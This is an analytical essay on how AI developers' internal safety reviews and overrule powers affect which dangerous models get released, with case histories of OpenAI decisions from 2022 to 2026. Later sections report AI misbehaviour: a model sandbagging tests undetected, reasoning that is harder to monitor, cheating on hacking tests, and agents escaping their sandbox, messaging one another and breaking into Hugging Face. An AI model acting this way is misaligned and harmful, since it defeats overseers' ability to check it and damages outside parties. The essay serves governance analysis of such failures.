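# Internal review and the power to overrule in AI developers' safety sign-off

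## What a safety sign-off is and what the power to overrule adds

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and then mostly decide for themselves whether to go ahead. A *sign-off* is the recorded decision that a model may go ahead, whether to more training, use by the company's own employees or release to the public. Specialists usually judge the model first, and then someone more senior decides. To *overrule* someone is to use the authority of one's position to replace their decision with one's own. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, the senior people can overrule the specialists.

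An internal safety review can still be a check when senior people can overrule it and nobody outside the company looks at it. Much depends on whether the senior person can only turn a yes into a no, or can also turn a no into a yes. The same two people, making the same mistakes at the same rate, can let through 6% or 44% of dangerous models depending on that rule.

### From test results to a decision

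OpenAI's procedure is a good example because the company has published it step by step. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, staff start with automated tests. Each test has a preset score at which OpenAI treats the model as possibly having reached a dangerous level of ability. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker may find a way around refusals, and they treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

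They write up the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or testing by outsiders. A model that has crossed a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. After reviewing both reports, the group recommends deployment, asks for more testing, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

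But the group only recommends. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI also says that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group can't hold up a release by failing to reach a view. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, is above the chief executive. It can demand reports, review decisions, and delay or halt a release, and the full board can reverse those decisions.

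Some of this is changing. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came near the threshold for critical hacking ability. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. In 2025 the group's job was to review every deployment that the framework covered, so "may" seems to loosen the requirement, though it could just be imprecise drafting. Sign-off is also moving earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning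 (training by trial and reward).

Anthropic's process has a similar structure. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for flaws in it. All of this material, including the criticism, goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who together approve the company's risk assessments and the plans that follow from them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, are told afterwards. Their explicit approval is required only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other AI systems already pose.

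### Which way the overruling goes

*Overruling to stop* means reversing an approval so that the model does not go ahead, and *overruling to clear* means reversing a refusal so that it does. Someone who can do both has the *final say*. OpenAI's chief executive has the final say over the Safety Advisory Group, but the SSC can use its power to delay or halt to overrule the chief executive to stop. A *one-way veto*, such as a hospital's research ethics committee has, is a refusal that no superior inside the organisation can reverse. If a reviewer has a one-way veto, a superior can only overrule to stop.

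Suppose, using invented numbers, that the staff miss 20% of dangerous models and the senior reviewer, who has less time and knows less about the tests, misses 30%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so the senior reviewer is just as likely to miss a dangerous model that the staff missed as one they caught.

- If the senior can only overrule to stop, a dangerous model gets through only when both of them miss it: 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%.
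- If the senior has the final say and judges alone, the staff's opinion drops out and 30% get through.
- If the senior can only overrule to clear, everything the staff miss gets through, plus 30% of what they caught: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44, or 44%.

With no senior, 20% of dangerous models get through. A senior who can only stop models cuts that by more than two thirds, but giving this senior either of the other powers is worse than having no senior, partly because this senior is a poorer judge than the staff. Even with a much better senior, who misses only 10%, the power to clear still lets 28% through. As long as the staff's own judgements stay the same, a power only to clear models can't reduce the number of dangerous ones that go out.

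The logic comes from the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, whose 1986 paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems* compares two ways of organizing fallible people who accept or reject projects. In a hierarchy, a project needs a yes from both levels. In what they call a polyarchy, a project that one decision maker rejects gets a second chance with another, so a single yes is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. A polyarchy suits a market for new products, where another firm can pick up an idea that the first wrongly rejected. It suits decisions about dangerous models much less well. A boss who can overrule a reviewer's no but not a reviewer's yes turns the company into a polyarchy, because a yes from either of them is enough to clear a model.

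Sah and Stiglitz (1985) give the simplest formulas in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, a six-page version of the theory. If each reviewer says yes with probability p, the hierarchy accepts with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). They also show that the arrangement matters only when the reviewers disagree, so a second review is worth having only if a split decision ought to mean no. In the numbers above, the staff and the senior disagree about 38% of dangerous models, which is the gap between 6% and 44%.

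A senior with the final say could choose to treat every no from the staff as binding, and get the 6%. Sah and Stiglitz considered a similar argument, that a hierarchy can always decide to run itself as a polyarchy, and thought it misleading. They reasoned that the right to intervene brings an obligation to intervene when the occasion arises, so a hierarchy can run as a polyarchy only if it makes a hard commitment not to intervene. A one-way veto is such a commitment, but a chief executive's habit of listening to the safety staff, though good to have, is not.

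In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the draft of their 1986 article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) note that a rule that both reviewers must approve is equivalent to a rule that either may veto if communication between them takes no time or resources. When it does, a reviewer who hasn't answered holds up the model under an approval rule but not under a veto rule. OpenAI's advisory group has neither an approval power nor a veto, since the leadership can go ahead without its answer or despite its objection.

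### The price of a second no

When two people can each stop a model, the company will also stop more safe ones. If each raises a false alarm over 10% of safe models, both will clear a safe model 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time, and the company will wrongly stop the other 19%. It would wrongly stop 10% if the senior judged alone, and 1% if the senior could only clear models the other person had stopped.

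Whether adding a veto is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they would do. Compared with the staff alone, a senior who can only stop releases catches 14 more of every 100 dangerous models and holds back 9 more of every 100 safe ones. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, the veto is worthwhile when releasing a dangerous model does more than about 64 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. That condition is easily met for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but not for one that might be rude to customers, which is presumably why companies don't have two people with vetoes review every product change.

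### Errors that everyone makes together

The 6% figure depends heavily on reviewers making errors independently. A *shared blind spot* is an error that all reviewers make together because they rely on the same evidence or have the same incentives. For example, nobody may have written a test for the ability that makes a model dangerous, so everyone who reads the test results approves it. If 10% of dangerous models fall into a shared blind spot and the other 90% still get through at the 6% rate, the total share that gets through rises from 6% to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.06 = 15.4%.

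More reviewers barely help. A third one who can also stop, and who also misses 30%, brings the figure down to 11.6%, and a fourth to 10.5%. No number of them brings it below 10%. (If the blind spot is already part of the 20% and the 30%, instead of coming on top, two reviewers let through 12.2%, and the floor is the same.)

| Arrangement | Dangerous models that get through | The same, with a shared blind spot in 10% of cases | Safe models stopped |
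|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide alone | 20% | 28% | 10% |
| Senior can only overrule to stop | 6% | 15.4% | 19% |
| Senior has the final say and judges alone | 30% | 37% | 10% |
| Senior can only overrule to clear | 44% | 49.6% | 1% |

Sah and Stiglitz were far more optimistic about adding reviewers. They showed that an organisation with enough reviewers in the right arrangement can screen perfectly, however fallible each person is, provided each does better than chance. In their model only cost prevents this, and Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, later worked out how large a panel is worth paying for. But the proof multiplies the reviewers' error rates together, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Sah and Stiglitz themselves give one reason to doubt that they are. When the person at the top picks both the subordinate and the successor,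 pairs in which both are competent or both are incompetent become more common. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group.

What would lower the floor is a reviewer who looks at different evidence, or one who has nothing to lose by saying no. That is the main argument for *external review*, meaning review by people whom the organisation neither employs nor can remove, such as a regulator or an independent auditor. *Internal review* is review by people whom the organisation employs, appoints or can remove, and its board counts as internal. (So do all three lines in the three-lines model of risk management, a common scheme for separating the managers who run a risk from the people who watch them.)

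A board committee made up of outside directors falls between the two. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair of the SSC, with the chief executive of Quora, a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony as members. None of them works for OpenAI's chief executive, so their incentives differ from the staff's, but their evidence differs much less because the company's leadership briefs them on the safety evaluations. Such a committee can catch a mistake that comes from haste or ambition, but it is unlikely to notice that a necessary test was never written.

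Outside experts could fill that gap, but OpenAI's written procedure makes them optional. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law, staff document why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail, and the company "may" ask outsiders for their view. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models, source code, training data and its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These four don't work for OpenAI and can gather their own evidence, which is needed to correct a blind spot.

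Still, the evaluators are there by agreement with the company they assess. Under Apollo's terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Those terms are decent for a report, but they don't give Apollo a vote in the go/no-go decision, which stays with OpenAI's leadership.

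### The reviewer who signs without looking

In the arithmetic so far, the senior has studied every case. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why a real senior often won't. They separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and proposes one. The superior chooses how much effort to put into investigating them herself. If she learns enough, she picks the project she prefers, and her formal authority gives her control over the decision. If she doesn't, she does best to approve the subordinate's proposal, because she might pick something worse on her own. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and when it happens the subordinate has the real authority.

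The superior rubber-stamps more when she has too many subordinates to keep up with, when she trusts that they want roughly what she wants, and when the decision is urgent. Urgency matters because investigating keeps the product off the market for longer. If she trusts her subordinates enough and the deadline is short enough, she approves without checking.

If the senior in the example can overrule the staff only to stop a model, and studies half the cases but approves the rest without studying them, the share of dangerous models that gets through is 0.20 × (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1) = 13%. If the senior studies none of the cases, the share is 20%, the same as if the staff decided alone.

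This argument may not fully apply to safety. Aghion and Tirole note that the superior is helpless because they assume she would rather have a project she doesn't much like than no project. When a model might be catastrophic, no project is the safe option, and a superior who doesn't understand the model could reasonably refuse to sign until somebody explained it to her. A chief executive might not do that, however. If every earlier model turned out fine and a rival launches next week, signing without reading can look like the sensible bet, and for most models it will be the right one.

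The power to overrule also affects how subordinates behave. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate puts less effort into investigating when the superior is more likely to step in. When the two want very different things, the subordinate may also withhold information that would help the superior investigate, since a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule. If their aims are close, being subordinate can encourage communication instead. So a chief executive who strongly disagrees with the safety staff is likely to hear less from them.

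Sah and Stiglitz found a different adjustment, in which reviewers in a hierarchy set a lower bar than reviewers in a polyarchy because each level knows the other is checking too. In their model this is sensible, because it lets through good projects that two strict reviewers would have rejected. But even a power used only to stop models can do harm if staff relax because they expect a check that doesn't happen. Suppose staff let their miss rate rise from 20% to 35%, counting on the senior, but the senior studies only half the cases and so lets through 65% of the dangerous models the staff missed. Then 0.35 × 0.65 = 22.75% of dangerous models get through, compared with 20% if the staff had worked carefully with nobody above them.

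### Pressure, and the cases that never arrive

All of these calculations assume that the staff write down what they think. Sah and Stiglitz deliberately left incentives out, to show how much goes wrong even without them. Inside a company, a specialist who expects the chief executive to clear the model anyway may soften the assessment or decide not to contest this one. The record then shows that both the staff and the chief executive approved, with no overruling. Aghion and Tirole considered measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but noted that the count needs a correction for subordinates who censor themselves because they know their proposal won't go through. A count of zero could mean that a company's leaders respect the safety staff or that the staff no longer say no.

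Some models are never reviewed. OpenAI's 2025 procedure applies to deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. The Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases, but someone first has to notice the ambiguity and bring the case to the group. If one dangerous model in ten never comes up for review, the arithmetic is the same as for a shared blind spot. Even with a senior who can only stop releases, 15.4% of dangerous models get through, and hiring more reviewers won't bring that below 10%, because they never see the models that skip review.

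## OpenAI's release decisions, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, that was supposed to check new models for serious risks before public release. In the first known breakdown of OpenAI's release reviews, Microsoft gave some users of its Bing search engine in India an early version of GPT-4 before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to Kevin Roose of the New York Times for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (June 2024). Microsoft denied the story at first and then confirmed it. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited the article in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

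In the India case, nobody consulted the board, so there was no decision to overrule. When two companies share a review panel, each can assume that the other has checked with it, whether sincerely or because the assumption is convenient.

### The model that the lawyers had supposedly excused

A second dispute emerged from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI over the company's turn from charity to business. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, now runs a competitor. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and jurors saw a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no.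 According to techyes (2026), which reposted The Verge's report, she had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and she sent the model to the board anyway.

The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to another repost, diyhaven858's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. That creates a conflict, because Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended at the same trial that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that Molo raised this with David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired by Musk's side as an expert on charities. Schizer answered that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. But Molo had asked him to assume the conduct occurred, so his answer isn't evidence that it did.

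The two versions could both be true if OpenAI released the model before the board had finished with it, or if the New Yorker had the wrong model. Otherwise it is reasonable to believe Murati over Molo, since Murati was there and Molo had a case to win. But Murati isn't neutral either, since she testified that Altman undermined her and she now runs a rival company. OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered the specific claim in public. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports its general answer, which was that the lawsuit is mainly an attempt to hurt a competitor.

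If Murati is right, the board saw the model only because one executive doubted what her boss had told her and was senior enough to check with another executive. A junior engineer who heard that the lawyers had waived review would probably not have checked. Altman also wouldn't have needed to overrule the board, because a ruling that the model didn't need the board's review would have had the same effect and left no refusal on record.

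The nonprofit's board of directors ranked above all of them but depended on Altman for information. Natasha McCauley, a director until November 2023, testified that the structure required the leadership to keep the board informed and that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them. They fired him that month. After staff protested and Microsoft intervened, he returned within days, and McCauley resigned. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority over the chief executive but not real authority. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the replacement directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

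### The GPT-4o update

By May 2024 the Safety Advisory Group was reviewing capability reports and making recommendations before deployment. But the best-documented case of OpenAI launching a model despite reviewers' doubts involved flattery, which is outside the group's focus on catastrophic risks.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised and agreed with users excessively. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so the testers had no test results to support their impression. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched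 the update. It began withdrawing the update three days later and called the launch the wrong decision.

This was a shared blind spot, which the testers could have corrected because they had different evidence from talking to the model. They had no power to block the launch, though, so calling this an overruling slightly overstates their role in the process. OpenAI promised afterwards to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the user trials look good. That's the right lesson, but the mistake was unusually easy to learn from because millions of people could see the fault within hours and OpenAI could restore the old version. Neither advantage would apply if a model helped someone make a pathogen.

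The new *Preparedness Framework*, then ten days old, didn't require the Safety Advisory Group to review the update, because it covers incremental updates only when they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. In the same revision, OpenAI had moved persuasion risk out of the framework, saying it didn't meet the definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

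### Who decides under the 2025 framework

The framework tracks three kinds of capability that could do harm on that scale: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*. A model at *High* could make an existing danger considerably worse, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at *Critical* could create an unprecedented danger, and needs adequate safeguards even during development. In both cases the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the SSC and the board can intervene. The group's chair makes the group's final decisions when needed, and OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decision and its reasoning.

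Under the framework, the leadership makes the final decision on releases, decides how much money and staff the safeguards get, and approves changes to the framework itself. The advisory group only makes recommendations on releases and framework changes. A chief executive who doesn't want to overrule the group on a model can therefore change the rule that the model would break. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor.

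The document's best protection, though modest, may be that any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. A chief executive who clears a model against the group's advice therefore has to expect that the staff will find out. That carries some weight in a company whose staff once helped to reverse the board's dismissal of its chief executive within days, but it helps only if employees ask and the group has recorded its objections honestly.

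### The committee that can delay a release

When the SSC was formed, its members included OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, so he was helping to review his own decisions. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, with Bret Taylor leading it and Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman as the other members, and gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone joined in June. Altman was still a member when OpenAI added Zico Kolter, the machine learning professor who now chairs the committee. In September 2024 Altman left, and the committee gained the power to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns, as Fortune (2024) reported.

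At that point the power rested on the board's own decision. It got firmer support in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had reviewed the plan because a charity was giving up some of its control, let it go ahead in return for written commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, goes through them point by point. Several concern releases:

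- The SSC stays with the nonprofit, has a contractual right of approval over the company's safety and security actions, and can require measures up to and including halting a release.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not what shareholders stand to earn.
- The SSC's chair can't sit on the company's board, but can observe its meetings.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve on the nonprofit's board alone.
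- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. But they make that authority harder to take away, because OpenAI would have to break a promise to two state attorneys general. OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the board resolution that defines the committee's powers, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a safety and security action. They also can't tell whether the SSC has a one-way veto, because the full nonprofit board, on which Altman sits, may be able to undo a halt.

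In the same interview Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, citing confidentiality. When he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, he said, its questions and requests for data before a final review had delayed a model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that somebody at OpenAI can stop a model against the chief executive's wishes. It was given under oath and describes specific acts, although Kolter had an obvious interest in his committee looking effective. The public learned of the two delays only because a competitor sued. How much the testimony proves is hard to judge, because the public doesn't know which two models he meant, how long they waited, what changed in the meantime or how many releases the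 committee didn't question. A lack of pushback could mean that the leadership respects the committee, or that the committee asked for delays of a few days that caused little inconvenience.

The critics doubt that the SSC can do the job. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that the nonprofit has any staff to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive. When lawyers asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he said that it was a grantmaking organization and that the company "ensures safety". His answer was about research, so it is limited evidence about oversight. Still, a committee without staff has to rely on reports from the people it is checking, and McCauley described the same dependence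 in 2023.

In September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all except Kolter, were also directors of the company. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, also run companies that buy from OpenAI. I find the lack of staff more worrying than the overlap between the boards. The agreements bind both boards to the same mission on safety questions, but no legal duty can make up for not having read the evaluations.

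OpenAI has since partly addressed these criticisms. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He will be a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to be the second nonprofit-only director that the attorneys general required. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. A director with that background could notice that a necessary test is missing, which is hard to expect of a retired general or a media lawyer. He will not work on the committee full-time, because he is keeping his government position, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

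### GPT-6 Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating under the framework for Astra, a model still in development. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models under evaluation had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

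Eleven days later, on August 18, OpenAI reported that many of those workloads were still on hold. On August 28 it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and judged the safeguards good enough for release. On September 3, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning and two days after confirming the rating.

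In this case, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 version specifies none, and OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that point. OpenAI was rewriting the document by August 18, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It released Astra before publishing the new version.

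One can argue that OpenAI did not break its own rule. The general test for any dangerous model is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI says Astra's do. It set new requirements for its training environments and resumed the large training run only once they were in place, which closely resembles specifying a standard before continuing. Until September 1, the Critical rating was only a possibility, so the duty to halt had arguably not begun.

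I think most readers of the text would find the case against stronger. OpenAI paused only the parts of development that failed the new requirements and carried on with the rest. Not For Private Gain describes the safeguards as improvised at the moment of need, and the timing supports that description. Writing a standard in advance prevents anyone from fitting it to a finished model with a launch date. In August 2026, OpenAI was writing the standard, judging the model against it and preparing to sell the model within the same four weeks.

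OpenAI published a good deal of evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left open a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its normal safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also initially limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

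But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and puts less incriminating material there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to do this, and that Astra violates restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is reassuring about the model's tendencies, but the ability also matters for a sign-off, because test results mislead everyone who relies on them, from the advisory group up to the SSC, if a model hides what it can do. The framework's answer to deliberate underperformance is to find a way of testing that overcomes it, or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

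OpenAI didn't say in any of these posts who had made the decision. It mentioned neither a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group nor a review by the SSC, though both may well have happened. Kolter's two formal delays can't include the August pause, since he testified in May. If the SSC asked for that pause, it would be the most important use of its power so far, and OpenAI would have had good reason to publicize it. Altman said that the Trump administration had reviewed the model before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. That review was voluntary, and the White House hasn't published the terms, so it's unclear whether officials could have done more than object.

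### Who writes the evidence now

The team that had run the catastrophic-risk assessments may no longer have existed by then. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and gave the work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story, then added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW conceded that it should have asked for comment first, but the Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

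The two sides disagree mostly about a word. Neither disputes that separate leaders now handle separate risks, or that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, has moved to work on self-improving AI. The important question for sign-off is who can tell these leaders to soften a report. If they answer to the head of safety, as OpenAI says, their position isn't much worse than before. If they answer to the teams that build the products, as TNW says, the people who write the evidence would have the same boss as the people who want the launch. There's a fair argument for putting assessors close to the engineers, who know the models best and have to act on warnings. But this also makes it easier for a risk that falls between two areas to be left without anyone responsible for it.

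As far as is publicly known, OpenAI hasn't replaced the April 2025 framework. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which a court could hold it to because California can fine a developer that doesn't follow the framework it files under state law. According to Not For Private Gain, this document lacks both the rule about halting development at Critical and the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether safeguards suffice. OpenAI could therefore break these stronger commitments, which are in the April 2025 framework, without risking that fine.

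Yet on September 28, a few weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the new model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. Holding back a finished model is expensive in a race with Anthropic and Google, so the decision is real evidence that safety findings can outweigh commercial pressure inside OpenAI. But it doesn't show that anyone there can overrule the chief executive, because nothing suggests that he wanted to release the model.

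### Would a veto for the advisory group help?

An obvious fix is to give the chair of the Safety Advisory Group a one-way veto, so that the chief executive could no longer clear a model the chair had refused. With the earlier invented numbers, where the specialists miss 20% of dangerous models and the chief executive misses 30%, this cuts the share of dangerous models that are cleared to 6%.

The objection is that the leadership appoints the chair, for a one-year term, and would choose more carefully if the chair held a veto. A chair who objects too often is a nuisance as an adviser but with a veto could stop the company from selling anything. A strict candidate who would make a fine adviser might therefore never get the job. The motive needn't be cynical, since false alarms do more harm once they're binding and a reasonable chief executive would want fewer of them.

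How much damage this does depends on how often the chief executive already listens. If he accepts the group's objections 80% of the time and uses his own judgement in the other 20%, the share of dangerous models that get through today is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 10.8%. If a veto leads him to appoint a chair who misses a share *m* of dangerous models, 0.30 × *m* get through instead. The veto therefore lets more dangerous models through if *m* is above 36%.

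| How often the chief executive already follows a no | Dangerous models that get through now | A veto backfires if the new chair misses more than |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | Cannot backfire |
| 50% | 18% | 60% |
| 80% | 10.8% | 36% |
| 95% | 7.2% | 24% |

So the objection is strongest where the veto is least needed. If the chief executive ignores the group, giving even a feeble chair a veto can't do harm. If the chief executive nearly always listens, a slightly more lenient chair is enough to cancel the veto's benefit. The table also doesn't account for the written objection that a strict adviser leaves when the chief executive overrules them, which the SSC can find and act on. A lenient chair who approves would leave no such objection.

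OpenAI's history includes one case of a review body gaining power, and its appointments did not get weaker. When the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) went from making recommendations to being able to delay releases, Altman left it and a machine learning professor took over. After the SSC had used that power, Christiano joined it. The Foundation describes him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. But Altman doesn't appoint the SSC by himself, and two attorneys general were watching, neither of which is true of the advisory group.

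That suggests changing who appoints the chair before changing the chair's powers. The SSC could appoint the chair for more than a year and have a veto over any dismissal. Alternatively, a refusal by the chair could suspend the release until the SSC ruled on it. Because the refusal would not be final, there would be less reason to fear appointing a strict chair, and the power to clear a refused model would pass from the chief executive to people who don't run the business. The SSC would also have to examine the cases where the specialists and the chief executive disagree, so it would need staff who can read the evaluations. Neither change would have helped with Bing in India, or with a model that someone says the lawyers have already exempted, unless the group also had the right to call in any model it hears about.

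## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and who could have stopped the tests

Halting a release could not have prevented OpenAI's worst known safety failure, because the company never meant to release the model mainly responsible. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. Each copy of a model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task without human direction. It ran on a virtual computer that OpenAI had tried to close off from the internet. Hundreds of these agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. A research prototype that only a few employees used did most of the damage.

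The agents found flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and reached the internet through it. They also used the server to leave messages for one another. OpenAI's staff saw signs of this in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, and each time the company either continued the tests or soon restarted them.

### Late May: a team sees the messages

In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes on the package server, at first to ask for files they couldn't reach. By May 26 some had got onto the internet. Around then an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whether the team told anyone.

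Training continued. Missing a warning during training does more harm than it seems to, because the model keeps learning whatever behaviour earns rewards. OpenAI later found that its models had been rewarded for tampering with their surroundings, and that this behaviour increased during one of the runs behind the prototype. The agents that set up a new message board in July had trained in the weeks when the old one was available.

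### June 27: stopping "was not required"

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the test "was not required".

OpenAI doesn't say whom the on-call staff advised. They may have had the power to stop the test and chosen not to, or they may have passed their opinion to the researchers running it, who presumably wanted to finish. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice either, but one likely reason is that the agents had been assigned to hack, so hacking looked like the test working. The staff may also not have known how serious the break-in was. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server the evening before, but OpenAI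 mentions responders finding evidence of this only on July 5.

There is no public sign that anyone took the question to the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC. Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know whether the SSC heard about any of the earlier escapes.

### July 5 to 7: repair and restart

Late on July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the package server. The next day responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they knew about and rebuilt it. On July 7 OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.

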